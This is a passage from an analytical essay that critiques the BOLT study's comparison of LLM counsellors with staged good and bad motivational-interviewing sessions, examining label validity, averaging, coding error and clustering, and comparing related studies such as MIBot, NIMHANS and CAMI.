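Even so, the criteria did not determine every result. The team counted support for the client and reflective listening as signs of quality, yet therapists normalise and reflect on consequences more often in the low-quality sessions. Some of these "reflections" may be closer to warnings. In the 2018 paper's low-quality example, a doctor tells a mother that her son's ear infections show he is being exposed to smoke.

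Questions are another exception. When the two students counted questions by hand, the number per turn did not differ significantly between good and bad sessions. BOLT reports more questions about experiences in the good sessions. Both results can be right, because BOLT counts only open questions and the students counted all of them. For example, the low-quality counsellor's "Is it like every weekend?" is a closed question, so it would be in the students' count but not in BOLT's. GPT-4's poor result on questions as a counsellor therefore depends on GPT-4, as the coder, separating open questions from closed ones correctly.

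The Michigan team also trained classifiers, programs that learn to predict a session's label from its transcript. In the table, accuracy is the share of sessions the program labelled correctly. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

| Information given to the classifier | 151 sessions (2018) | 259 sessions (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 52.3% | 59.8% |
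| Counts of reflections and questions, and their ratio | 83.4% | 79.5% |
| Words and word pairs | 82.8% | 87.3% |
| All features | 87.4% | 88.0% |

These results show that the two groups differ consistently, and that the difference can be detected from the text without the speakers' voices. A program given only the number of reflections and questions a counsellor used can label about four in five sessions correctly. Ali and colleagues reached 87% with MISC codes, so the pattern does not depend on one way of describing the sessions.

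High accuracy does not show that the labels are valid. The team used reflections to help decide which sessions were good, so a program that counts reflections should reproduce those decisions. If the team had wrongly treated talking about the weather as a sign of good counselling, a classifier that counted mentions of the weather would have done just as well. Testing the labels would require a judgement of the same sessions that did not depend on the team's criteria, such as whether the clients later changed their behaviour. That change can't be measured here because most of the clients were acting.

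However, the criteria come from the MI literature, and both Michigan papers cite studies that link counsellors' skills to better outcomes for clients. If those studies are right, a session with many reflections and no unwanted advice is likely to be better than one with few reflections and a lot of unwanted advice, even if both were staged. How strong the evidence for that link is remains a separate question, which the High-Low corpus doesn't have to answer.

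The staging is also defensible. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues point out that medical training often uses simulated patients. A demonstration of bad MI can teach students what to avoid, perhaps better than a real session could, because the faults are easy to see. But a teacher with seven minutes to show bad counselling has good reason to exaggerate, and will fit in more bad advice than a real counsellor would in the same time. The direction of the difference between the groups is therefore more trustworthy than its size. This helps BOLT, whose rule uses only the direction to decide which side of the average is good.

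Narrower names for the labels would be safer. The 2018 paper offers "guideline adhering" and "guideline non-adhering" as alternatives to high and low quality. With those names, BOLT's main result is that GPT-4 offers solutions more often than MI guidelines recommend, as counsellors do in videos that demonstrate breaking the guidelines. That result is well supported, but the videos alone don't justify calling GPT-4's behaviour low-quality therapy.

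The narrower names also make it easier to see that some counsellors in the low-quality sessions confront and scold their clients, which may be the worst thing about those sessions. BOLT has no code for confrontation. GPT-4 often offers solutions, as the low-quality counsellors do, but it praises clients' strengths six times as often as they do, and nothing in BOLT's results suggests that GPT-4 scolds clients.

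### The "average" therapist

Chiu and colleagues say they calculated the human average "across all human therapy conversations", but the figures in their supplement are the midpoints between the two groups, such as 25.9% for problem-solving. An average over all human turns would be lower, because the high-quality sessions are longer and more numerous. They contribute 3,907 turns and the low-quality sessions only 1,539, so the pooled figure is

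(3,907 × 21.2 + 1,539 × 30.5) / 5,446 ≈ 23.8%.

The choice doesn't affect GPT-4's result on problem-solving, which is far above both numbers, but it matters when a model is close to the average. The table shows what happens to three of GPT-4's results when the same kind of statistical test, with the same strict threshold, uses the pooled average.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 | Midpoint | Result with midpoint | Pooled average | Result with pooled average |
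|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on emotions | 13.8% | 10.5% | Desirable | 12.3% | Uncertain |
| Reflection on consequences | 23.4% | 21.8% | Uncertain | 20.1% | Undesirable |
| Problem-solving | 57.8% | 25.9% | Undesirable | 23.8% | Undesirable |

Both changes make GPT-4 look worse. The pooled average is closer to the high-quality sessions than the midpoint is, so it is harder for a model to fall on the high-quality side. On frequency, GPT-4 has four desirable and six undesirable results with the midpoint, but three desirable and at least seven undesirable results with the pooled average.

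The midpoint is a reasonable place to divide the two groups and, unlike the pooled average, it doesn't depend on how many sessions are in each. The mix of sessions depends on what people happen to upload and what researchers happen to search for. Low-quality sessions fell from 52% of the corpus in 2018 to 40% in 2019, but that isn't evidence that counselling improved.

Neither number shows how often a typical counsellor offers solutions, because the corpus consists of sessions that people made to be especially good or especially bad. That would take a sample of typical sessions. GPT-4 may offer solutions twice as often as the average human therapist, but BOLT can't establish that.

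### What AnnoMI adds

A second public corpus, AnnoMI, improves on the High-Low corpus. Wu, Balloccu and colleagues describe it in *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023). They found 346 videos of good and bad MI on the same two websites and got permission to use 119 of them, which contain 133 conversations, 110 of high quality and 23 of low quality. They had a professional service transcribe these because they had found many wrong words and mismatched speakers in the High-Low transcripts.

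Ten experienced MI practitioners, recruited by Wu and colleagues through an international network of MI trainers, then coded what the counsellors and clients said. They labelled each counsellor utterance as a reflection, a question, "input" or something else. Input covers giving information or advice, presenting options and setting goals.

The average counsellor in a high-quality conversation reflects in 28% of utterances and gives input in 11%. In the low-quality conversations, the figures are 7% and 33%. The contrast is greatest just after a client has defended staying the same, when low-quality counsellors give input 54% of the time and high-quality counsellors most often reflect (37%). The two groups differ little in their use of questions, as in the students' counts.

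BOLT used GPT-4 to code error-prone transcripts. Here, human specialists working from clean transcripts found the same contrast between listening and telling, which makes BOLT's account of the human sessions more credible. However, the low-quality figures come from only 23 conversations, with a total of 860 utterances, including the clients'.

AnnoMI does much less to validate the labels. The word "expert-annotated" in the title refers to the coding of utterances. Wu and colleagues took the high and low labels from the videos' titles, descriptions and narration, and argue that these are enough because the uploaders are professionals and the literature defines good MI clearly. Their corpus also shares 42 videos with the High-Low corpus. Having the ten practitioners rate each session's quality without seeing its title would have tested the labels, but the paper reports no such ratings.

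Wu and colleagues asked the practitioners whether the conversations resembled real MI. Of the six who answered, five agreed at least somewhat that the counsellors did, and four that the clients did. These answers are encouraging, but the group is very small. Since five in six of the conversations show good MI, the answers also provide little evidence about whether the bad ones are realistic.

*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) describes the AnnoMI sessions as conversations between actors, and explains that researchers use them because access to real sessions is restricted. *Towards Detecting Need for Empathetic Response in Motivational Interviewing* (2021) calls all 259 High-Low sessions role-plays. People who work with these collections know the sessions are acted, but those who later write that a chatbot resembles a bad therapist tend not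 to mention it.

### Bad sessions that nobody staged

Real poor sessions are almost impossible to find with the Michigan team's method, because counsellors don't upload their own bad sessions under titles like "bad MI". These sessions may also look quite different from staged ones. A tired counsellor might repeat the client's last few words over and over, miss a hint about a death in the family, or let the conversation drift until the hour is up. Such faults don't make a good teaching video, because a viewer might not notice them. Clinicians also behave differently in role-play than with real clients, so even a sincere imitation of a bad session may not resemble a real one.

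In AnnoMI's low-quality conversations, sustain talk starts at about 10% of what clients say and rises to a little over 40% by the middle, as MI theory would predict for someone who is being lectured. It then falls to around 12% by the end, when change talk is at around 30%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some clients say something like "Yeah, maybe" to end the session, though a real client could also choose not to come back.

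Chats on 7 Cups, a website where people in distress talk to peer listeners, give some idea of what unstaged helping looks like. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) applied an expanded version of the MITI codes to 14,797 listener messages from 734 conversations. Listeners tried to persuade in 13% of their messages, reflected in 11%, asked open questions in 17%, asked closed questions in 13%, and talked about themselves in 11%.

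These percentages are not directly comparable with AnnoMI's, because the listeners are not therapists, they were typing, and each message could have up to three codes. But the listeners don't closely resemble either of AnnoMI's groups, since they reflect far less than the good counsellors in the videos and lecture far less than the bad ones. They also tell their own stories and make small talk, which hardly feature in the criteria for the High-Low labels.

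Of the 17 codes, the people who coded the chats agreed least on persuasion, with an agreement of 0.42 compared with 0.95 for open questions. Counsellors in demonstration videos deliberately make unwanted advice easy to recognise, but in a real conversation it can be hard to say whether "my sister found that walking helped" is advice, a story or an attempt to keep the chat going.

So we don't know whether GPT-4 resembles the bad counsellors that clients actually meet. If those counsellors are mostly inattentive and aimless, GPT-4, which praises its clients and makes plans in more than half of its turns, might resemble them even less than it resembles good counsellors. It could still be a poor counsellor, but with faults that human counsellors rarely have.

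### Therapies in which advice is part of the method

Even a perfect set of MI sessions would define quality only for MI. The Michigan team explained in the 2019 paper that they left other methods out because the standard for judging counselling changes from one approach to another. Chiu and colleagues likewise say that a model has to be assessed within a particular approach for the results to be interpretable, and they mention problem-solving therapy as a method that might judge quality differently.

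The 2019 paper found that counsellors in the good sessions matched their clients' language style more closely than those in the bad sessions did. In a 2016 study of text-message counselling led by Tim Althoff, later BOLT's senior author, the more successful counsellors mirrored their clients less and took more control of the conversation. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues attributed the difference to the medium and the method, since MI asks counsellors to support clients rather than direct them. If they are right, a behaviour that is a good sign in one kind of counselling can be a bad sign in another.

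CBT differs from MI on the behaviours for which BOLT faults GPT-4. CBT raters give credit for homework. Suppose a smoker has already decided to quit and dreads the hour after work. A CBT therapist might explain how cravings rise and fall, then work out with him what he will do then. BOLT would code this as psychoeducation and planning, and a therapist who did it often would get an undesirable result on both. An MI counsellor would have good reason to hold back if the client were still undecided about quitting, so the difference lies in the client's situation as well as the method.

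Chiu and colleagues run into this problem with psychoeducation. They write that therapists commonly begin with it, to set objectives and tell clients what to expect, and they criticise the models for leaving it too late. Their example is a therapist introducing cognitive restructuring, a CBT technique. Yet BOLT counts frequent psychoeducation as undesirable because it is more common in the low-quality MI sessions. Chiu and colleagues therefore judge the timing of the models' psychoeducation by a standard illustrated with a CBT example, but its frequency by a standard drawn from MI.

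The instructions in BOLT's main experiment were adapted for MI, so it is fair to hold the models to MI's standard there. That standard is less fair to a chatbot whose user has only asked it to act as a therapist, because that user has not chosen a method and may well want advice. The repeat on HOPE takes the standard further from MI by applying the High-Low figures to clients from other kinds of therapy. A model that taught a CBT technique to a client from a CBT session would therefore move towards an undesirable result, even though it was doing what CBT requires.

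## What a count of behaviours can and cannot show

When the smoker whose workplace has gone smoke-free says "sure I can quit", the human therapist asks a six-word question, while GPT-4 replies with more than 100 words of praise and suggestions. A coder would probably give the therapist's question one code and GPT-4's reply three or four.

This is a problem for the second premise, that BOLT's counts are accurate and comparable.

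### Several behaviours in one turn

Chiu and colleagues do not report the average number of codes per turn, but it equals the sum of their 13 frequencies. GPT-4's frequencies add up to 342%, or 3.4 codes per turn. Therapists average 2.1 in high-quality sessions and 2.0 in low-quality ones. GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 average 3.0, and the smaller Llama 2 averages 2.7. Most behaviours will therefore look more frequent in the models, whatever kind of counsellor they are.

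Dividing each frequency by the total for that kind of therapist removes this advantage. Problem-solving, for example, makes up 57.8 / 342.4 = 16.9% of GPT-4's codes. The table gives this share for every behaviour.

| Share of all codes | GPT-4 | High-quality sessions | Low-quality sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on needs | 11.7% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| Reflection on emotions | 4.0% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
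| Reflection on values | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Reflection on consequences | 6.8% | 8.4% | 12.9% |
| Reflection on conflicts | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Reflection on strengths | 11.4% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Question about experiences | 8.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Question about perspectives | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Question about emotions | 0.6% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Problem-solving | 16.9% | 9.9% | 15.3% |
| Planning | 16.7% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
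| Normalising | 13.3% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Psychoeducation | 4.8% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

As a share of codes, GPT-4 still does more problem-solving than either group of therapists, but only 1.1 times as much as the low-quality group, compared with 1.9 times when counting by turns. The other models' results change more. Problem-solving makes up 16.6% of GPT-3.5's codes and 15.4% of the larger Llama 2's, about the same as in low-quality sessions. The smaller Llama 2's share is 12.6%, exactly halfway between the high- and low-quality sessions. The finding that all four models offer more solutions than low-quality therapists therefore depends on counting by turns.

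BOLT classes GPT-4's rate of reflection on emotions as desirable, but these reflections make up 4.0% of GPT-4's codes, which is closer to the 3.2% in low-quality human sessions than to the 6.8% in high-quality ones. Reflection on consequences moves the other way, from slightly closer to the low-quality sessions to clearly closer to the high-quality ones, so measuring by share does not make GPT-4 look worse on every behaviour.

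The share of turns shows how often a counsellor replies to a client with a suggestion, while the share of codes shows what the counsellor concentrates on. Suppose one counsellor asks a smoker what he enjoys about smoking and recommends gum in the same turn. Another asks the question, listens to the answer, and recommends gum in her next turn. Solutions make up half of each counsellor's codes, but they appear in all of the first counsellor's turns and only half of the second's. The share of codes therefore doesn't reflect that the second client got to answer before hearing about gum, which matters in motivational interviewing.

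Shares also depend on each other, because they add up to 100%. If GPT-4 praised its clients less and changed nothing else, its share of problem-solving would rise. Neither measure captures how many suggestions a turn contains. GPT-4's reply about gum, patches, breathing and walking would get one code for problem-solving, the same as a reply with one suggestion.

The share of turns is the more relevant measure for BOLT's main claim about solutions, since clients experience a conversation one reply at a time. The share of codes is a useful check on the claim that the models reflect more than human therapists. GPT-4 averages 1.3 reflection codes per turn, compared with 0.9 in high-quality human sessions. But reflections make up 37% of GPT-4's codes and 40% of the therapists' codes in those sessions, so GPT-4 reflects more per turn mainly because it says more.

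### How much is too much

BOLT's rule ignores the size of a difference, so a model that reflected on its client's strengths in every turn would get a desirable result. With one of BOLT's two simulation methods, GPT-4 does so in 97.8% of its turns after the client shares a positive emotion, compared with 15.9% in high-quality sessions.

The rule also omits a necessary test of whether the good and bad sessions differ from each other. The gap of 0.3 percentage points that leads the rule to class GPT-4's planning as undesirable would fail such a test, because its standard error (roughly how far chance alone would move it) is about 1.1 points.

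A target range would avoid both faults. Researchers would calculate how often a behaviour occurs in each high-quality session, find the range that covers, say, the middle 80% of those sessions, and check whether the model's rate is below, inside or above it. BOLT's supplement does not give rates for individual sessions, so as a rough substitute we can treat anything between half and double the average for high-quality sessions as acceptable.

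By this standard, GPT-4 is outside the range on six of the 13 behaviours. It does too much problem-solving, planning, normalising, psychoeducation and reflecting on strengths, and asks too few questions about emotions. The low-quality therapists are outside the range on three. They reflect too little on emotions and on strengths, and rarely invite a different perspective. Reflecting on strengths is the only behaviour on both lists, and GPT-4 does it too much while the low-quality therapists do it too little.

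The limits are arbitrary, and a narrower range would add more behaviours to both lists. Even so, GPT-4 differs from good counsellors mostly in ways that bad counsellors do not. Its planning would still be far outside a narrower range, but from that we could conclude only that it plans much more than good counsellors do, and nothing about bad ones.

A range cannot replace clinical judgement either. A client who has decided to quit may need a session spent mostly on planning. For some behaviours, such as scolding, the right amount is zero, even if a few good sessions contain some.

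### How accurate the coding is

All of these figures depend on GPT-4 having coded the turns correctly. Chiu and colleagues tested its coding on the 283 hand-labelled therapist utterances. The two labellers, who had helped to define the codes, agreed fairly well with each other (0.78 out of 1). The team then split the utterances at random five times. Each time, they took the examples for GPT-4's instructions from 60% of the utterances and tested GPT-4 on the rest, about 113.

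On average across the codes, the human annotators had also given 56.0% of GPT-4's labels (precision), and GPT-4 found 59.5% of the annotators' labels (recall). The macro-F1 was 57.7%. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is low if either is low, and "macro" means that every code has equal weight, however rare it is. GPT-4 did much better than random labelling, which scored 14.1%.

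Fewer than 44% of all the labels in BOLT may be wrong, because poor accuracy on rare behaviours would lower the macro average even if GPT-4 recognised common ones well. The paper does not give the accuracy for each code, so we can't tell how well GPT-4 recognises problem-solving. It also does not give separate figures for human and model turns, although the labelled utterances include both.

The supplement includes some of GPT-4's labelling mistakes. In one, a speaker says they hope there won't be any issues this time and promises to go over something with the client. The annotators labelled this normalising, but GPT-4 labelled it problem-solving. In a longer turn about an injured foot, the speaker sympathises, recommends ice, and suggests a doctor's appointment if the pain persists. The annotators labelled this normalising and problem-solving. GPT-4 missed the normalising and added planning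 because of the appointment. In another long turn, about healthy snacks, GPT-4 missed a question and added psychoeducation.

These examples are too few to establish a pattern. But BOLT faults GPT-4 as a counsellor for both planning and psychoeducation, and in each of the two long turns GPT-4 as a coder labelled one of these behaviours where the annotators did not. If it often labels a suggestion as a plan too, that would help explain why it codes 57% of its own turns as containing planning.

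### How coding errors can create a difference

Coding errors are less worrying if they are equally common for human and model turns. *Beyond survivorship bias*, a paper on AI-generated drug candidates, gives the algebra for this case. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) uses sensitivity, which is the same as recall, and specificity, which is the share of cases without a feature that the coder correctly leaves unlabelled. The relationship is

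observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90% in both groups, a true difference of 10 percentage points looks like 7. Equal error rates therefore make a real difference look smaller, but they can't create a false one.

Unequal coding errors can create a difference between humans and models where none exists. In a hypothetical sample of 100 human turns and 100 model turns, 20 of each offer a solution, and the coder correctly labels 16 of the 20 in both groups. The human turns are short, so the coder wrongly labels only 4 of the 80 without a solution (5%). The model turns are long and full of helpful phrases, and the coder wrongly labels 24 of the 80 (30%). It therefore reports solutions in 20 human turns and 40 model turns, so the model seems to offer solutions twice as often, although the true rates are identical.

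The human total in this example is correct only by luck, because 4 missed solutions cancel out 4 false ones. The same thing happened in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which tested language models as labellers of social media posts. One model, Zephyr, put the share of hateful tweets at 43.0%, which was the true figure, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are correct. BOLT's results on how therapists respond to clients are especially vulnerable to labelling errors, because they need correct labels on two turns, the client's and the therapist's.

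If researchers know how often the coder errs, they can correct the totals. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, uses the formula

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

In the example, the correction gives (40 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 20% for the model and (20 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 20% for the humans, so the false difference disappears. But it needs separate error rates for human and model turns for each of the 13 codes, which BOLT does not provide.

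We can still work out how large the coding errors would have to be to explain a result. Suppose that GPT-4 offered solutions in 30.5% of its turns, as the low-quality therapists do, and that the coder made no mistakes on human turns and found every real solution in GPT-4's. The coder would then have to wrongly label 39% of GPT-4's remaining turns as offering solutions to produce the 57.8% figure. Errors that large and that one-sided are unlikely, so GPT-4 probably does offer solutions more often than the low-quality therapists. A false-positive rate below 6% would be enough to explain the smaller Llama 2's lead in offering solutions, and a rate of about 7% would explain GPT-4's lead in psychoeducation. Errors of that size are quite possible for a coder with a macro-F1 of 57.7%.

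*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that the rarer a label is, the more false positives distort its measured rate. In low-quality sessions, 2.0% of therapists' turns were labelled as asking about perspectives. A false-positive rate of 2% could produce that figure even if the therapists never asked such a question.

Coding errors can also hide a difference. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a language model to classify speakers at city council meetings, with 87.7% accuracy. When the researchers corrected for the model's mistakes, the main comparisons still held and the differences became larger. They also warn that uncorrected labels can give badly misleading confidence intervals, even at 90% accuracy. Better coding might therefore strengthen some of BOLT's conclusions and weaken others.

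The best remedy is to have people label a random sample of the turns used in the results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes two methods for correcting the final estimates with such a sample, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both require researchers to choose the sample by a known random procedure, but neither requires assumptions about how the labelling model errs. For BOLT, the sample should include plenty of turns from both humans and models, and ideally the annotators would not know which were which, although the style would often reveal it.

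### Turns from the same session are not independent

BOLT's statistical tests treat each of GPT-4's 4,893 turns and the human therapists' 5,446 turns as independent evidence. But turns from the same session tend to be alike. A counsellor who lectures in one turn will probably lecture in the next, and a client who keeps asking what to do will get suggestions throughout. The turns therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent turns would.

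Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here *m* is the average number of turns per session. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if turns from the same session are no more alike than turns from different sessions, and 1 if all turns within a session are identical. The human sessions have 5,446 / 259 ≈ 21 turns each. If *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 2, and the 5,446 turns contain as much information as 2,723 independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 3, and they contain as much as about 1,815.

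BOLT does not report *ρ*, so these values are only illustrative. The number of turns is also uncertain. Another table in the supplement lists 3,753 therapist utterances, or 14.5 per session, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Using 14.5 turns per session would reduce the two design effects to about 1.7 and 2.4.

Clustering would not change the result on GPT-4's problem-solving, because the difference is so large that it would pass BOLT's test even if all the turns in a session were identical. Smaller differences are less certain. GPT-3.5 has a clear result on frequency for all 13 behaviours, but a design effect of 2 would make its results for reflection on values, reflection on conflicts and questions about perspectives uncertain. A design effect of 3 would also make the larger Llama 2's desirable result for questions about experiences uncertain.

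Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating a rate for each session and comparing sessions instead of turns. BOLT would then have 155 good sessions and 104 bad ones to compare with the model's, which is still enough to detect large differences.

### Single replies and whole conversations

BOLT's supplement gives separate rates for its two simulation methods, but combining them using the printed numbers of turns does not produce the rates in the main table. For GPT-4's reflection on strengths, 68.3% of 3,837 single replies and 31.1% of 1,056 conversation turns would give a combined rate of 60.3%, but the main table has 39.1%.

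Swapping either the two sample sizes or the two rates gives the right total, but other tables in the supplement suggest that the rates are in the wrong columns. For single replies, the client's words come from the transcripts, so the number of client turns with a particular code should be the same for every model. Clients in the transcripts talk about changing in 1,553 turns. GPT-4's total for this code is 2,284, which leaves 731 turns for the simulated client. GPT-4 reflects on strengths after 44.4% of the 2,284 turns. The two printed rates combine to 44.4% only if the 76.2% under single replies applies to the 731 simulated turns and the 29.5% under conversations applies to the 1,553 real ones. The same check works for GPT-3.5.

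The rates given earlier for GPT-4's single replies and conversations should therefore probably be swapped, and about four in five of its turns are replies to what clients said in the videos, not to a simulated client. The table shows some of the rates with the columns swapped.

| Behaviour | GPT-4, single replies | GPT-4, conversations | Llama 2 (70 billion), single replies | Llama 2 (70 billion), conversations |
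|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on strengths | 31.1% | 68.3% | 20.9% | 35.4% |
| Question about experiences | 29.9% | 29.4% | 52.4% | 32.7% |
| Problem-solving | 61.5% | 44.2% | 43.5% | 54.1% |
| Planning | 54.4% | 66.8% | 39.3% | 64.1% |
| Normalising | 39.9% | 65.7% | 18.4% | 22.5% |

GPT-4 praises and reassures clients far more in conversations than in single replies, but offers fewer solutions. The larger Llama 2 offers more solutions in conversations. The differences do not change GPT-4's verdicts on these five behaviours, but one verdict for the larger Llama 2 depends on the method. In single replies, it asks about the client's experiences more often than therapists do in high-quality sessions (48.9%), which would count as desirable under BOLT's classification. In conversations, it asks less often than therapists do in low-quality sessions (39.1%), which would count as undesirable.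 The combined result is desirable because most of the turns are single replies. With equal numbers of each, the rate would be 42.6%, just below the human average of 44.0%.

BOLT's instruction to match the style of the therapist's earlier turns may explain part of the difference. When the model writes a single reply, those turns come from a human, who often asks short questions. In a full conversation, the model has only its own earlier turns to imitate, so an early habit may reinforce itself. The simulated client may also behave differently from the people in the videos, and BOLT's figures can't separate the two explanations.

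## Why other MI yardsticks rate LLM counsellors above human ones

The third premise is that the behaviours BOLT counts are the ones that matter. One way to test it is to compare LLM sessions with human ones on other measures. Several teams have done this with MISC or MITI, and in some of their studies the LLM counsellors scored higher than good human ones.

### MIBot and the High-Low corpus

MIBot, a University of Toronto chatbot that runs on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, tries to move smokers towards a decision to quit. Ali and colleagues, a group of engineers and clinicians, began with a few sentences telling the model to act as a skilled MI counsellor. They tested each version on simulated smokers and on colleagues playing smokers, and the clinicians read the transcripts. They found that MIBot talked too much, made assumptions about how much the client smoked, skipped the small talk, and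 moved on to planning too early. The final instructions tell it to keep replies short, try complex reflections, avoid giving advice without permission, and leave planning until the client seems ready.

The 106 smokers, recruited and paid through the website Prolific, chatted with MIBot by text for a median of 19 minutes. GPT-4o then coded the conversations with a simplified version of MISC. Ali and colleagues coded the High-Low corpus the same way and compared MIBot with those human sessions, which BOLT also uses.

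| Measure | MIBot | High-quality sessions | Low-quality sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent share | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Reflections per question | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Change talk, as a share of change and sustain talk | 59% | 53% | 23% |

MIBot does better than the good human counsellors on the first measure and falls between the good and bad ones on the second. The human average of 2.3 is unreliable because its standard deviation is 5.7. A ratio can't go below zero, so a few sessions with very high ratios must be raising the average. MIBot's standard deviation is only 0.3, so nearly every smoker got about the same mix of reflections and questions.

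The change talk result is weak evidence about the counsellor, although Ali and colleagues call it perhaps the most important sign that MIBot works. MIBot's clients were real smokers who had agreed to talk about smoking, whereas most clients in the High-Low corpus were acting. A client in a demonstration of bad MI resists because that is part of the role.

Like BOLT's coder, this one has not been shown to be equally accurate on LLM and human counsellors. Two MI experts and two other team members checked it by labelling 821 utterances by hand. Agreement among all the raters, including the coder, was reasonably good for the counsellor's utterances (0.68), but all 821 utterances came from conversations with MIBot. The coder did give the two groups of human sessions very different scores, so it can at least tell a demonstration of good MI from a demonstration of bad MI.

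### What the smokers thought of MIBot

After the conversation, the smokers rated MIBot's empathy on the CARE questionnaire, which has ten questions and a maximum score of 50. The average was 42, and 11% gave full marks. In an earlier study of nurses in primary care, the average was 46, and 48% of patients gave full marks. The groups are not closely matched, since the nurses saw patients in person, while the smokers were paid to chat with MIBot by text. Still, MIBot had a higher MI-consistent share than good human counsellors but a lower empathy score than the nurses, so following the rules of MI more closely may not make a counsellor seem more caring.

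MIBot's lowest mark was for making a plan of action with the client, so the smokers seem to have wanted more planning. But Chiu and colleagues criticise GPT-4 for starting to plan earlier than human therapists do, and the Toronto clinicians had a similar worry about MIBot and told it to hold back. The smokers may have been right, or they may have wanted help that MI counsellors avoid giving too soon. Either way, a counsellor can't fully satisfy both the scheme and the client on planning.

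The smokers also rated their confidence that they could quit, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average rating rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.6 just after it, and was 4.5 a week later, a rise of 1.7 points over the week. About 60% of the smokers became more confident, 28% did not change, and the rest became less confident. The importance they gave to quitting rose by 0.5 points. Their readiness to quit rose by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

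The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the rise in confidence MIBot caused. The team had kept 106 of 159 participants, mostly because their confidence was low, and people selected for a low score tend to score higher the next time even without any intervention. Paid participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. For comparison, Ali and colleagues cite an earlier, partly scripted version of MIBot that raised confidence by 1.3 points, and another study in which human counsellors raised it by 2.5 points over five sessions. Neither result replaces a control group, and the team plans a randomised trial.

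### Ten models and one psychiatrist

The strongest result in favour of LLM counsellors comes from the National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro Sciences (NIMHANS) in Bengaluru, India. Jha and colleagues tested ten models on two sets of transcripts. As in BOLT's single replies, the models wrote the therapist's turns while the client's words stayed the same. Two raters scored the results with MITI.

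The first set contains 96 transcripts that the team wrote from training videos and memories of past clients. An addiction psychiatrist then rewrote the therapist's turns as well as she could, with no time limit. The best models, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as she did. All ten models reached MITI's "good" level on every main measure except the ratio of reflections to questions, and none confronted a client or gave unwanted advice.

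The same psychiatrist was also one of the two raters. The study hid from the raters who had written each version, but she had written 96 of them and could well have recognised her own. This might have made her rate them more generously, or more harshly if she was trying to be fair. The other rater, a clinical psychologist, had not written any, and the two agreed well on most codes.

The second set contains 34 real clinic sessions led by an addiction psychiatrist. Jha and colleagues gave the transcripts to the three best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Google's smaller Gemma 3. Gemini ranked first on 26 and the psychiatrist on seven.

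| Measure | Psychiatrist | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 39% | 96–99% |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8–8.7 |
| Median words per turn | 7 | 27–46 |

The ranking gives equal weight to five things: the two summary scores for technique and relationship, the two measures of reflection in the table, and brevity. Brevity is meant to penalise models that ramble, but as one of five measures it has little effect on the average. A model that has the longest turns of the four therapists but comes first on everything else still has an average rank of (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6. A psychiatrist who has the shortest turns but comes last on everything else averages (1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.4.

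The ranking also leaves out MITI's count of how often a therapist affirms the client, emphasises their freedom to choose, or seeks their collaboration. In the crafted set, the psychiatrist did these things more often than any model. Jha and colleagues call such statements the spirit of MI and say they are the most strongly related to change talk. The raters agreed poorly on what counts as seeking collaboration, so that part of the count may be unreliable, but the psychiatrist would probably have done better in a ranking that included this measure.

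A passage from a real session shows where the gap comes from. A patient describes finding his father drunk at half past nine in the morning, and later adds that his father took his drink straight. The psychiatrist asks, "No dilution?" At the same point, Gemini tells the patient that his father's drinking drew a clear line for him about what he considers acceptable. When the patient later says that he played sports and didn't drink until after he graduated, the psychiatrist says "Okay", and Gemini reflects that he made a conscious choice to be different from his father. Gemini's replies are more insightful, but the patient heard only the psychiatrist's, which kept him talking.

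### Studies in which the models fall short

Other teams have compared LLM counsellors with human sessions on similar measures, with less flattering results. In *CAMI*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) built a counsellor that works out how ready the client is to change, looks for a topic that might motivate them and chooses an MI technique before replying. They tested it on simulated clients, alongside the same language model simply prompted with a description of MI, and compared both with the human counsellors in AnnoMI. A classifier and GPT-4o coded the behaviours. GPT-4o also rated partnership and empathy on the MITI's 1-to-5 scales.

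| Counsellor | Reflections per question | Complex reflections | MI-consistent share | Partnership | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, high-quality | 1.28 | 51.4% | 82.4% | 2.97 | 3.49 |
| Humans, low-quality | 0.34 | 14.2% | 40.5% | 2.26 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 0.18 | 37.6% | 85.0% | 2.15 | 3.04 |
| GPT-4o with CAMI | 0.56 | 57.3% | 96.6% | 2.58 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 0.34 | 13.1% | 55.4% | 2.08 | 2.57 |
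| Llama 3.1 with CAMI | 1.11 | 60.5% | 90.7% | 2.37 | 3.33 |

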